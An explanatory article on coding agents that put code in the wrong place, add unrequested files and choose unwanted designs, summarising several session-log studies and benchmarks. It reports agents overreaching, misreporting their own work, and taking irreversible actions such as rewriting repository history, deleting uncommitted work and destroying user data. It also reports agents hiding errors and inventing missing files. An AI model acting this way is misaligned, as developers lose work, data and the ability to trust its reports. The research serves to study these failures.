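# When AI coding agents misplace code, create unwanted files and make design choices the developer did not want

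## How a coding agent decides what to write and where

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a software project's files and run commands in it, over many steps. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project, changes files, runs the tests and reports back. Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Cursor are among the best known. The agent's set of changes is called a patch, and a reviewer reads it as a diff, which lists the lines added and removed.

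Agents often write working code that developers do not want to keep as it is, because it is in the wrong part of the project, comes with files nobody asked for, or follows a design the developer would not have chosen.

In an invented example, a task-management web service written in Python has four folders in its repository (the directory tree that holds a project's files and their history). Code in `routes/` receives requests from the web, `services/` holds the rules for what the application does with them, `repositories/` reads and writes the database, and `tests/` contains the automated tests. The developer asks an agent to "add CSV export of a project's tasks", CSV being a plain-text table format that any spreadsheet program can open. The agent reports success, and the export works. But the agent has put the export logic in a new file, `export.py`, at the root of the repository instead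 of in the existing folders. It has also added a one-off script for testing the export and a page describing its own work, `EXPORT_SUMMARY.md`. Finally, it has made the project depend on pandas, a large data-analysis library, although Python's small built-in `csv` module would have been enough.

This patch contains all three failures. `export.py` is misplaced because this project keeps such logic in `services/`. The summary and the script are unwanted files. The pandas dependency is an unwanted design choice because, for the sake of a few lines of code, every installation of the service must now download a big package and somebody must keep it up to date.

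### The model, the harness and the first prompt

A language model only turns text into more text, so another program, called the harness, has to open the files and run the commands. The harness supplies the model's tools, instructions and permissions. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agents and define an agent as a model plus a harness. A harness can be as small as about 100 lines of Python, as in Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system in their sample. Its benchmark results are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although the figures are self-reported and come from different models. Most of the extra code in the commercial products handles safety, recovery from errors and the user interface.

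A tool is an operation the model can call by name, such as searching the project for a string, reading a file, editing a file or running a shell command. The model writes the call in a fixed format, and the harness carries it out.

A model's context is everything it receives with a request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the context when a developer starts a conversation with Codex CLI. A system message, the tool definitions and instructions for the particular model come first. The harness then adds a description of the sandbox (which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network), any developer instructions from the configuration file, the user's standing instructions (ordered from general to specific), and a short note giving the working directory and the type of command shell. The developer's request comes last.

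None of these items is the project's code. For the task service, the first prompt would contain the repository's path and the sentence about CSV export, but it would not mention the `services/` folder unless the standing instructions did. Those instructions are usually in an instruction file, a text file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` that the harness gives the agent. The file typically describes the project's conventions and its build and test commands. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Aider, an older open-source agent, is the only one of the eleven whose prompt includes a ranked map of the repository, trimmed to a size limit.

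### The loop

From the first prompt onward the work runs in a loop. For the CSV request it might go like this:

1. The harness sends the prompt. The model answers with a tool call, say a text search for "tasks".
2. The harness runs the search and appends the result, a list of matching lines with their file names.
3. The harness sends the longer prompt back, and the model asks to read one of the files, or several, or none.
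4. At some point the model asks for an edit to an existing file, or for a new file with a given path and content. The harness writes it to disk.
5. The model asks to run the tests, and the harness appends their output.
6. The model returns a plain message with no tool call, such as "CSV export added". The loop ends and the developer can type again.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups these steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that the phases blend together. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a session (one continuous conversation) that begins with "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first runs the tests and gets three failures, then reads the source file and the test file, then edits the source and reruns the tests, and finally reports that all three pass. Anthropic counts each of these four steps as a turn. Bolin would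 count them all as one turn, since he uses the word for everything between the developer's message and the agent's reply. Researchers who study conversation logs usually use it for a single message within a session, from either the developer or the agent, and this sense is the most convenient for describing what developers experience.

In most of the eleven harnesses, the loop ends when the model stops calling tools. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and the result is something the agent "believes works". Some harnesses add a check. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, sends the model back to work if it has changed code without producing new evidence that the code runs. This check catches an untested export but doesn't detect when a tested one is in the wrong folder.

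### What the model has to go on

The model draws on the text in its context and what it learned in training. Training supplies general programming habits from other people's code, but little or nothing about one team's unwritten rules. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, includes a small example of such a habit causing an error. A developer asked an agent to deploy some code, and the agent joined two commands with `&&`, as is common in Bash. The machine was running a version of PowerShell that rejected the command. The shell's name would have given the model a reason not to assume Bash, and it is one of the few facts Codex includes in its opening prompt.

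The agent's context can also lose material that is still visible in the conversation on the screen. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) explains that language models are stateless, meaning they retain nothing between requests, so the harness must resend whatever matters each time. Ark, a small teaching agent that Valente built, resends a summary of what it has read and searched, plus the full record of its four most recent steps. Codex resends the whole conversation until the length passes a threshold, then replaces it with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. Agents limit what they resend because hundreds of tool calls can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one request.

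Anthropic warns that detailed directions given at the start of a conversation may drop out of the summary during compaction, and advises developers to put lasting rules in `CLAUDE.md`, which the harness supplies again with every request. A new session starts without the earlier conversation. Claude Code saves some notes of its own between sessions, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first. Still, a developer who explained on Monday that export logic goes in `services/` cannot count on that instruction being in the context on Tuesday unless somebody wrote it down.

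### Where the location, the files and the design get settled

Where an agent puts new code depends heavily on its search. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses looks up code by embeddings, numerical representations that let a search match by meaning. They search by keyword, pattern and file name, so the results depend on the words the model tries. In the task service, a search for "csv" or "export" returns nothing, because no export exists yet. A search for "tasks" would find the route, the service and the database code, and the file names alone would make the layering fairly clear. If the model starts writing after the first search, it has no reason to prefer another location to the root of the repository. Tang and colleagues call this pattern premature action, meaning that the agent acts before it has gathered enough of the relevant project state.

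Creating a file also takes less knowledge than editing one. Claude Code's edit tool replaces an exact string that must occur only once in the file, so the model has to reproduce the existing text correctly. If it gets the text wrong, the tool returns an error, and the model can correct the edit on the next pass. Creating `export.py` takes only a path and some content, and a path in the wrong folder is still valid, so a misplaced file produces no error. This difference does not prove that agents prefer new files. While building Ark, Valente found that the model sometimes produced patches for files it had never read, so he added a rule to the system prompt requiring it to read every file before changing it.

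Harness makers also write rules against unnecessary work. OpenCode's prompt includes "Never create files unless they're absolutely necessary", and Claude Code's forbids features and refactoring beyond the request. Barbaste and colleagues found similar rules in six of the harnesses, though the newest Codex prompts have dropped them. They suggest that the models have by now learned this norm in training, but reading source code cannot show whether that is true. They also found prompt text in OpenCode stating that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, though no code in the tool enforces this. They call prompt text "a behavioral wish, not a mechanism". Permission systems are a mechanism because they can block an action until the developer approves it, but the developer still has to notice that the path is wrong.

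The agent settles the design as it writes the code. The request for CSV export leaves open whether to use `csv` or pandas, and whether to load all the tasks into memory or stream them. When neither the task nor the repository points to an implementation, the agent makes a default choice, which code it has already read can influence. If the agent asks the developer about dependencies at all, it may do so only after it has written its choice into the patch.

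### What passing tests leave open

Agents rely on tests because tests give the loop a clear signal. In the task service, the old tests pass because the patch barely touches the old code. A new test that compares the exported text with the expected text also passes, but it would pass whether the export used `csv` in `services/` or pandas at the root, and whether or not the agent had created `EXPORT_SUMMARY.md`.

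Tests can constrain part of each choice. A test that calls the export's web address requires the route to exist. A test that imports a function from `services/` requires the function to be available there, though it could be a single line that calls `export.py`. A check on the list of dependencies would detect the addition of pandas. But a developer has to think of each check in advance, and ordinary tests of behaviour do not include them.

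Valente's benchmark for Ark has ten tasks on a toy e-commerce program, each described without naming the files to change. For the three refactoring tasks (restructuring code without altering what it does), tests of behaviour must pass both before and after the work, so passing them does not show that the agent changed anything. The benchmark therefore includes separate scripts that inspect the structure of the code, for instance to confirm that a function has moved to another file. One of the four feature tasks was a CSV export of order reports, which Ark completed in six tool calls. The feature tasks had only hidden tests of the requested functionality, so this result shows that the export worked but reveals little about whether a maintainer would have liked where Ark put the code.

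Two patches passed the visible tests but failed hidden checks even on plain correctness. In one, Ark fixed the handling of the invalid orders that the tests covered, but an order whose customer had no `id` field still raised the wrong type of error. In the other, it renamed a function and updated the test, but left another module importing the old name. The experiment used one run per task with a small model, gpt-5.4-mini, so two failures in ten is not a useful estimate of the rate for stronger agents. The failures do show that a patch can pass every test the agent can run and still be incomplete.

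### Editor and command line

Developers use agents in two main settings. An IDE agent works inside an integrated development environment, or code editor, as Cursor and GitHub Copilot do. A CLI agent runs from the command line, where developers type text commands. Some products offer both, and Anthropic says the loop in Claude Code is the same in either setting.

The information the agent receives and the developer's chance to step in can differ between an editor and a terminal. Gemini CLI, Google's agent, has a companion package for editors that adds the editor's error messages and changes in open files to the conversation. A developer working in an editor may also notice `export.py` appear in the file list while the agent is still working, whereas someone who hands over a larger job in a terminal may first see it in the finished diff. The logs that Tang and colleagues examined are loosely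 consistent with this. The median CLI session had five messages from the developer and the median IDE session had three, which they connect with earlier research describing terminal use as broader delegation and editor use as closer collaboration. They caution that the two groups also used different agents for different work, so the setting itself may not be the cause.

### Instructions and intentions

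Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent error. In instruction misalignment, the agent does not do what the developer explicitly told it to do. In intention misalignment, it follows the developer's words but misses what the developer meant. As an example of the second, they describe a developer who asked "could we paginate?" about a page of trending memes. The agent built infinite scroll, where more items load as the reader moves down, and called it pagination. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. Infinite scroll was still a defensible reading of the request.

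Every problem with the task service patch is intention misalignment, since the developer never mentioned folders, documentation or libraries. (Tang and colleagues would count it only if the developer objected in the conversation; their data would not capture someone who silently deleted the summary file.) If the repository had an `AGENTS.md` saying that business logic goes in `services/` and that new dependencies need approval, the same patch would break two explicit instructions. The developer would then have to get the agent to act on information it already had, rather than supply missing information. `EXPORT_SUMMARY.md` would still be intention misalignment, because developers rarely think to forbid a file they don't expect.

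## How often agents depart from what developers want

The task service patch does not show how common its three failures are. Tang and colleagues made the most detailed count from real work, using 20,574 sessions across 1,639 public repositories. They counted a failure only if the developer objected to it in the conversation.

### From chat logs to episodes

About 14,800 of the sessions come from SpecStory, a tool that saves agent conversations as text files, which some developers commit to their repositories along with the code. The rest are command-line sessions from an early release of a dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. Together, the sessions span September 2024 to April 2026.

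There were too many sessions to read by hand, so Tang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.4, to extract the failures. It processed each session as a whole, since an objection in the eighth message may refer to an instruction in the third, and wrote one record per breakdown (an "episode") with supporting quotations. The researchers checked 100 records and found that GPT-5.4 had repeatedly flagged behaviour that no developer had complained about and blamed agents for things that could not be confirmed from the log. They therefore added a second pass, in which GPT-5.4 compared each record with its own quotations. This pass kept 16,118 of the 29,896 records.

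Two human experts then read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them genuine. They also rated how completely the method captured the failures in 30 full sessions, giving it an average of 1.77 out of 2. When 500 sessions were rerun with Claude Opus 4.8, it produced 362 valid episodes, compared with 340 from GPT-5.4, with a similar mix of types. The episodes are therefore probably real, and the method finds most of the failures that developers complained about.

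The discarded records suggest how much falls outside that limit. About 15% of them, or some 2,060, were criticisms of an agent for doing something unrequested when the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. Some of these developers may have welcomed the extra work, and others may have deleted it without comment. Fewer episodes of overreach (the agent doing more than the request covered) stayed in the count, about 1,640. Another 8.7% of the discarded records depended on project facts missing from the quotations. The second-pass instructions give an example that closely fits `export.py`: a claim that a file structure is wrong when nothing shows what structure the developer intended.

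### The seven forms

Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven forms. The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have more than one label.

| Form | What the agent does | All | IDE | CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Breaks a rule or limit the developer stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread intent | Acts on a wrong interpretation of the request | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
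| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misreports the state of its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Faulty implementation | Writes incorrect code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Wrong project diagnosis | Misunderstands the code or the technical problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Overreach | Acts beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Execution error | Issues a malformed or misdirected command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

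Constraint violations can involve how the developer wants to work as well as the code. Some agents asked for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required. In another case, a developer wanted a minimal database change that would let a single column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow.

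None of the forms is specific to misplaced code, unwanted files or unwanted designs. As with instruction and intention misalignment, the label depends largely on what the developer had already said. A complaint about `export.py` or pandas would count as a constraint violation if a stated rule covered it, and otherwise probably as misread intent. The definition of misread intent includes choosing the wrong approach and over-engineering a solution. An agent can also misplace code after a wrong diagnosis, when it traces a bug to the wrong layer and applies its fix there.

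`EXPORT_SUMMARY.md` would normally be overreach, which makes that 10.20% the nearest thing in the study to a figure for unwanted files. It is not very near. Overreach also includes unrequested infrastructure, architectural changes and edits made in answer to a question. In one case a developer asked why slide 2 was in landscape format, and the agent changed the aspect ratio of the document, although the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. In 39.29% of overreach episodes the agent had also misread the developer's intent. (Measurements of over-editing, covered under "Keeping edits within the request", look for surplus changes in the patch itself and do not need a complaint.)

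When agents report their own work inaccurately, it matters here mainly because developers take longer to discover the other failures. One agent said it had completed 10 out of 10 tasks, and the developer reported a missing database column in the next message.

### What caused them

The most common cause, at 36.49% of episodes, is what Tang and colleagues call instruction-following failure, where the agent ignored a clear instruction and nothing in the conversation explains why. In another 26.85%, the labelling model could not determine a cause. No episode has both labels, so for about 63% of episodes the study shows what went wrong but not why.

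The identified causes are an underspecified request (15.36%), acting prematurely (11.11%), expanding the scope (9.47%), losing earlier context (4.30%) and letting a default override a stated preference (2.44%). Cause labels are among the less reliable labels. Two human experts chose the same cause for 65% of a sample, and GPT-5.4 matched their agreed answer 72% of the time.

The figure for lost context is low, but it may leave out some cases. A chat log doesn't necessarily show what the harness removed from the model's context during compaction, so lost context may have caused some of the unexplained failures.

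The 2.44% figure for defaults covers only cases where the developer had stated a preference and the agent followed its usual habit instead, for instance by adding checks for edge cases to a script that the developer wanted kept minimal. It leaves out unwanted defaults on matters the developer never mentioned. Nobody had mentioned libraries in the task service, so the choice of pandas would not count. A complaint about it would more likely be labelled "underspecified request", the cause of 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes.

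The two largest forms of departure are misread intent and constraint violations. Many cases of misread intent began with a gap in the request that more precise wording could have closed. In constraint violations, the developer had already stated the rule, and in 73.68% of them the agent failed to follow an instruction for no known reason. Clearer wording may help prevent these violations too, but nothing in the study suggests it would be enough.

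### What they cost and who put them right

Tang and colleagues found that in 90.50% of episodes the only harm was extra effort or lost trust, as the developer had to read, reassess or explain again. In 8.44% the agent damaged the code or the wider system in a way that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. In these episodes, agents finalised a release without confirmation, rewrote the repository's history and deleted uncommitted work, or downgraded core packages in an environment for training models. One agent helping with passwordless login changed a cloud configuration and, according to the developer, destroyed existing user data.

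The boundary between wasted effort and easily reversed damage is unreliable. The study defines wasted effort as output that never reached the project, so even a trivial stray file on disk should count as damage. The study counted the slide with the wrong aspect ratio as damage, but not the infinite scroll that a developer got instead of pagination, even though the agent described the scroll as already implemented. GPT-5.4 did worst on the severity label, matching the experts 64% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 drew this boundary differently. Severe damage was rare under both models, but 90.50% is better read as "most".

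Few conversations show how an episode ended. In the 1,504 that do, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% of cases, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The last figure probably understates agents' ability to correct themselves, since a mistake that an agent fixes before anyone complains does not normally become an episode.

Developers took over most often after overreach, in 13.33% of the cases with a visible ending. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because clicking an undo button is easier than describing a rollback in a prompt. If so, this would weaken their expectation that the logs capture overreach fairly completely, because a developer who clicks undo and carries on leaves no trace in the conversation.

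The researchers add that developers were watching and caught the mistakes early, so the low rate of lasting damage does not show that the agents are safe by themselves. Catching mistakes early becomes harder as developers hand over longer tasks.

### In the editor and at the command line

IDE sessions had 0.132 episodes per developer message, and CLI sessions had 0.051. The median IDE session has three developer messages, and the median CLI session has five. At a constant rate, a median session would contain about 0.40 episodes in an IDE (3 × 0.132) and 0.26 in a CLI (5 × 0.051). A developer might therefore expect roughly four episodes in ten typical IDE sessions and two or three in ten typical CLI sessions.

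The difference almost disappears in long sessions. The longest 5% of sessions have at least 25 messages in an editor or 59 in a terminal. At those lengths, the same calculation gives 3.3 episodes in an editor and 3.0 in a terminal.

The rate per message does not show that command-line tools follow their users better, because it also depends on how people divide up their work. Suppose one developer requests a feature in a single message, another requests the same feature in six small steps, and each also sends one message to complain. The agent failed once in each session, but the first has one episode in two messages and the second has one in seven.

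The composition of the two groups causes further trouble:

- The agent is unknown in 8,631 of the 12,231 IDE sessions, and SpecStory does not record which model was running.
- The CLI sessions are concentrated in the later months, so they may have had better models.
- Half or more of the 517 Codex sessions contain just one message from the developer. An objection to the agent's work usually needs a second message, so a count by product would flatter Codex.

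The difference in the kinds of failure is better supported. Constraint violations make up about half of the CLI episodes and a third of the IDE episodes, while faulty code is nearly three times as common in the IDE. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison within SpecStory alone to check whether the two data sources explained these differences, and both shrank but remained. Damage by CLI agents also reached further, probably because they more often deploy software and manage version control. Among cases with any system damage, 31.03% of CLI cases affected the wider project and 7.82% affected something outside it, such as a live service, compared with 12.70% and 1.60% of IDE cases.

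### Whether agents are getting better

The number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The trend line that Tang and colleagues fitted drops by 0.000264 a day, or about 0.12 over the whole period, which is large compared with the IDE average of 0.132. Some of the fall may be due to the growing number of CLI sessions, which have a lower rate. The published checks that separate IDE and CLI sessions don't test this, because they cover the mix of failures rather than the overall rate.

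Over the same months, constraint violations and inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of departures, while wrong diagnoses, faulty code and overreach shrank. The increase for constraint violations is statistically significant in the editor and at the command line separately, but the increase for inaccurate self-reporting is significant only when data from the two are combined.

The share of constraint violations can grow even as their number falls. If monthly episodes fell from 100 to 50 while the share of constraint violations rose from 30% to 40%, violations would drop from 30 to 20. Agents have most likely improved faster at writing correct code than at obeying instructions. Tang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the training signal is responsible, since model developers can reward code for passing tests much more easily than they can measure whether an agent respects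 a user's stated limits.

### How much agent code developers keep

SWE-chat records what happened to the code as well as the conversations. It relies on Entire.io, an open-source tool that records sessions and links them to commits, the saved sets of changes in a repository's history. The current version, from September 2026, contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 developer prompts and 2 million tool calls.

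For each session they could clearly match to a commit, Baumann and colleagues replayed the agent's edits in order to identify every line it had written, then checked which of those lines were still in the commit. They found 59.4% of them there. Developers had deleted 29.8%, and most of the rest had been replaced by the agent or edited by the developer. The calculation excludes sessions in which humans wrote all the committed code, so it omits cases where developers rejected everything the agent wrote.

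Deleted lines could include a summary nobody wanted, but also a throwaway script that had done its job, so they don't measure bad code. Moving `export.py` by hand into `services/` could also register as a deletion, because the method works on lines within files. Baumann and colleagues examined 100 deletions to see how often code had simply been moved. In 92, the code did not reappear in the commit in any form, in four it came back with few changes, and in four there was some similarity. Relocation therefore explains at most a small part of the discarded code.

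A line can also survive even if nobody wanted it. For example, if the developer of the task service commits the whole patch without reading it, `EXPORT_SUMMARY.md` counts as a success. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% where humans and agents both contributed. The agent may have done better work in the first group, or the developers may have checked its code less closely.

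Developers pushed back in about half of all turns, interrupting the agent in 4.5% and objecting after it had finished in 45.7%. A language model still rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100, so much of the pushback seems to be part of getting to an acceptable result. The ratings probably overstate the agents' success, because sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely may be missing from the dataset. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if another 20% of sessions had ended that way and scored zero, the average rating would drop from 73.2 to 58.6.

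Papers that used the April 2026 release give different figures. Tang and colleagues, for example, cite it for 44% of agent code surviving and pushback in 41% of turns. They list interruptions separately, so the 41% corresponds to 45.7% in the current release, not 50%. The rise in surviving code from 44.3% to 59.4% does not necessarily show progress, because the dataset more than tripled in size between the releases and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%. Within the current data, the pushback rate stayed roughly level from January to September 2026.

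### Why one study finds ten times as many objections

Baumann and colleagues find an objection in nearly half of turns, while Tang and colleagues find an episode in only about 5% of CLI messages. The gap is odd because about 70% of the CLI sessions in Tang and colleagues' study come from the first release of SWE-chat.

Much of the gap must come from what each study counts. Under the SWE-chat labelling instructions, almost any change of course counts as pushback, including "on second thought, skip the tests" and messages that supply missing context. In those cases the agent may have done nothing wrong. Tang's team required a departure from an instruction or intention, asked for episodes that had materially impeded the developer, and then discarded almost half of the candidates. They also counted repeated complaints about one problem as a single episode.

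Because the two methods count different units, which one gives the higher count can vary. Suppose the developer of the task service replies, "Move this to `services/`, drop pandas and delete the summary." SWE-chat would record one pushback, while the other method could record three episodes because its instructions treat different defects as separate.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates coding-agent users from recorded sessions, uses yet another definition of pushback. It excludes messages that only add information the agent could not have had. It includes questions that cast doubt on the agent's choice, which SWE-chat's instructions may treat as ordinary conversation. A message such as "Why did you use pandas here?" could be classified either way.

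Labelling adds more uncertainty in SWE-chat than in the other study. Two people who sorted messages into pushback and everything else agreed in 94.4% of cases. The small model that labelled the full dataset, Qwen 3.5 9B, matched the human answers in 79% of cases. GPT-5.4 matched them in 83%, but it cost too much to run on complete transcripts. Errors in opposite directions offset each other in a total, but not necessarily fully, and Baumann and colleagues caution against taking the labels at face value. The data safely support the conclusion that developers object often, but the figure of 50% of turns depends on a broad definition and a fallible classifier.

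Both studies also rely on people who choose to publish their conversations with an agent. They tend to be early adopters working on open-source projects. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. A company with strict internal conventions might see more misplaced code, or less if its instruction files are good, but there is no way to tell from these logs.

### Comparing the tools directly

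Session logs are poorly suited to showing whether Cursor or Claude Code departs less from instructions. AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page, which presents the data as 31,930 accepted or rejected answers, notes that only one system answered each prompt. The logs therefore don't show what another agent would have done with the same request in the same repository.

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, v0 and Replit), adding features step by step and noting every failure, from small interface bugs to crashes. The group sorted the hundreds of failures into nine patterns: mismatched interfaces, mishandled application state, wrong business logic, database errors, failed connections to outside services, security holes, repeated code, poor awareness of the codebase, and bad error handling.

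Two of the patterns resemble misplaced code and unwanted design. In the example of repeated code, the agent wrote the same connection setup into two functions instead of creating a shared helper, so anyone who changes the access token must find and update every copy. The other pattern, poor awareness of the codebase, includes agents that edit the wrong component or lose track of the architecture as files accumulate. One agent wrote its own algorithm for comparing two strings instead of importing an existing library. This is the opposite of the pandas mistake, so a general rule such as "avoid dependencies" would not prevent both.

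DAPLab also found that agents often suppress errors to keep an application running. In a journal app, a button for generating a summary failed in the background while the user still saw a "Generating…" message. Such faults are also likely to be missing from session logs, at least until someone notices that the feature does not work.

The comparison is weak as a ranking. It marks only which patterns the group confirmed in each tool, so a tool that fails once in a hundred attempts can get the same mark as one that fails in half of them. The tests date from November 2025, when both Claude and Cline ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they describe products almost a year old. The observation that failures multiply as a project grows is plausible and useful, but it comes without rates.

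*SWE-Together* (2026) aims to compare agents fairly by giving them the same tasks and the same simulated user, whose requests follow a recorded session with a developer. It counts the corrections each agent needs, with explicit corrections counting in full and gentle nudges counting for less. Two agents can therefore write similar code but get different scores if one needed more steering. The simulated user can omit or depart from what the original developer wanted, so the benchmark also measures how faithfully the simulated user conveys the original requests.

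## Getting code into the right file and layer

Misplaced code can mean any of four faults. They look different in a diff and have different causes, so a precaution against one may not prevent another.

| Fault | What the diff shows | Example in the task service |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong directory or project root | A new file with an unexpected path, sometimes a full copy of a file that exists elsewhere | A new `src/services/tasks.py`, while `services/tasks.py` stays unchanged |
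| Wrong layer | A change in a plausible file, with logic or imports that belong in another part of the application | A database query inside `routes/tasks.py` |
| Parallel module | A new file that does what an existing module already does and imports nothing from it | A second function for fetching a project's tasks, next to the one in `repositories/` |
| Wrong lines | A change in the right file but the wrong function | A fix to the function that lists tasks, when the bug is in the one that counts them |

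One file can have several of these faults. `export.py` is in the wrong directory, and if it fetches tasks with its own database query, it also duplicates code in `repositories/`.

A wrong directory is the easiest fault to spot, because the path is at the top of the file's diff. The other faults depend on code that the diff leaves out. A reviewer reading a new query in `export.py` can't tell from the diff that `repositories/` already has an equivalent query. Imports are a useful clue. A route that imports the database library has probably skipped a layer, and a new module that imports nothing from the project may duplicate code the project already has.

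### Paths that start from the wrong folder

A program looks up a relative path such as `src/api/users.ts` starting from a folder called the working directory. If the model writes the path relative to one directory and the editing tool uses another, the file ends up in the wrong place.

A developer described what looks like a case of this in *Sonnet having a real tough time figuring out how to put files*, a bug report on Cursor's user forum about a version from August 2025. The developer's code was in `project-x/src/api/some-area/`. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet read the right file there but often wrote the updated version to `src/api/some-area/` at the top of the workspace. This created a new `src/` folder with a full copy of the developer's controller, including the changes. Telling the agent to move the files or reapply the changes to the original didn't work. Going back to the first prompt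 didn't reliably fix the problem either, and the repeated attempts used up a lot of paid tokens.

A reply in the thread advised the developer to update Cursor, name exact folders and paths in the prompt, check that Cursor had opened the correct project root, and add rules describing the project's structure. The developer answered that they already had a newer version and were explicitly referencing the project, its folders and its files. They said Sonnet still often seemed to assume the wrong working directory, though Grok Code, another model, had never caused the problem. The developer then mentioned that the folder open in Cursor was a parent folder containing several separate repositories, including a website, a backend and some cloud functions.

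This layout would explain the symptom, since a path that is correct inside one project is wrong from the folder above it. Nobody confirmed the cause before the thread closed, and we can't tell from one person's report how common the problem is. The layout may also hide the fault from review, because each project had its own Git repository and a stray `src/` folder beside them would not appear in any project's diff. A reviewer would see only that the agent claimed to have changed a controller and that the diff contained no such change.

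### Editing after too little reading

An agent with the right working directory still has to find where a change belongs. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* that agents' keyword searches miss structural relationships, such as which function calls which and which settings a module depends on.

*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents find relevant code, separately from whether they can fix it. It gave agents 848 issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from 203 open-source repositories in 10 programming languages and asked them to name the five most relevant regions of code for each. The answer key consisted of lines that agents had read in at least two successful runs on the same issue. A language model refined the key, and the researchers checked it by hand. Five general-purpose agents, including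 Claude Code and Codex, all running on GPT-5.4, found 64% to 68% of the files in the key but only 14% to 19% of the lines.

The five-region limit does not explain the low figure for lines, because the answer key still covers about 95% of them when cut to five regions. But the agents were asked for the most relevant code, so they may have chosen short passages. The key also records what successful runs read, which is much more than they had to edit, so an agent could miss most of those lines and still make its change in the right place. For new code, the missing third of the files may matter more than the missing lines. If `services/tasks.py` is among those files, the agent has little reason to put the export beside it.

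The researchers then tested whether better searching leads to better fixes. On 150 of the issues, they gave the same agent only the code regions that each tool had selected. The agent resolved 59.7% of issues with the answer key, 50.3% with Codex's selection and 48.0% with Claude Code's. It resolved 59.3% with the selection from CoSIL, a research tool that searches a graph of the code's structure and had found 79% of the lines. On easier issues, success jumped only once the agent could see between half and three-quarters of the key regions. Beyond that point irrelevant code did little harm, so it is safer for an agent to read too much than too little.

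An agent can find the right code and still edit it incorrectly. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 agent runs, across seven models and three harnesses, with the fixes that the projects had accepted. With the stronger models on two of the harnesses, SWE-Agent and OpenHands, 60% to 69% of failed runs had edited the right functions but still produced an incorrect patch.

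The researchers looked more closely at 914 such failures and attributed 39.7% of them to what they call coherence collapse, in which the agent reaches the right code and then overwrites or abandons its own progress. In five cases, the agent wrote a patch identical to the accepted fix and later destroyed it.

The same data give a rough figure for edits to the wrong lines. Of 1,607 failed SWE-Agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 Python projects, 14.8% reached the relevant code but changed mostly the wrong places. Another 10.0% were labeled "wrong function in file", which brings the total to about a quarter of the failures. The second label is odd, though, because those runs belong to a group of 914 failures that Kim and colleagues define as having edited at least half of the right functions.

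Finding the right code was much harder on PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in four programming languages. When GPT-5 failed with SWE-Agent, it had missed most of the relevant files or functions in 11.0% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 60.1% on PolyBench. Familiarity with the SWE-bench repositories may be part of the reason. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested models on altered versions of those repositories, with cues they might recognise from training removed. Performance fell by 6.0% to 14.4%, and agents spent more of their actions exploring. Models are unlikely to have seen a company's private repository in training, so results from well-known open-source projects probably overstate how easily agents find their way around one.

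### Facts the agent does not have

More searching cannot turn up a convention that nobody wrote down. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) offers a way to count such gaps, called coherence debt. For an edit *e*, it is

`D(e) = |C(e) − (R ∪ K)|`

where *C(e)* is the set of facts the edit must agree with, *R* the facts in the agent's recent context, and *K* the facts the model remembers from training. The debt is the number of required facts found in neither place. Suppose the CSV export depends on two facts: that export logic goes in `services/`, and that `repositories/tasks.py` has a function for fetching tasks. Training supplies neither. If the agent has read only the repository file, the debt is one, and the missing fact is the one that decides the location.

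The researchers tested this with four invented software libraries, so that no model could know them from training. Each task was to update code from version 1 of a library to version 2, with 12 requirements that a program could check. In 154 trials without the source files or the list of changes, no model met any of the requirements. With that information in the prompt, 299 of 300 trials met at least nine requirements, and 213 met all 12.

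That contrast is unsurprising, since nobody can guess invented rules. A second, more informative experiment used tasks with eight parts. Each part depended on one value stored in a file, and four tests depended on each part. For every value the researchers removed, the median trial failed exactly four more tests, so a missing value did not affect the other parts. Agents also used a value as reliably when it was 128,000 characters from the edit as when it was adjacent.

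Agents often carried on when facts were missing. When every required value was removed, Claude Opus reported the missing file in all its trials, but Codex CLI and opencode never did and confidently wrote the wrong code instead. Claude Haiku invented the missing file in three of eight trials. A developer cannot count on an agent to ask where export logic, for example, belongs. The agent may guess at a folder, and the diff will not show that it guessed.

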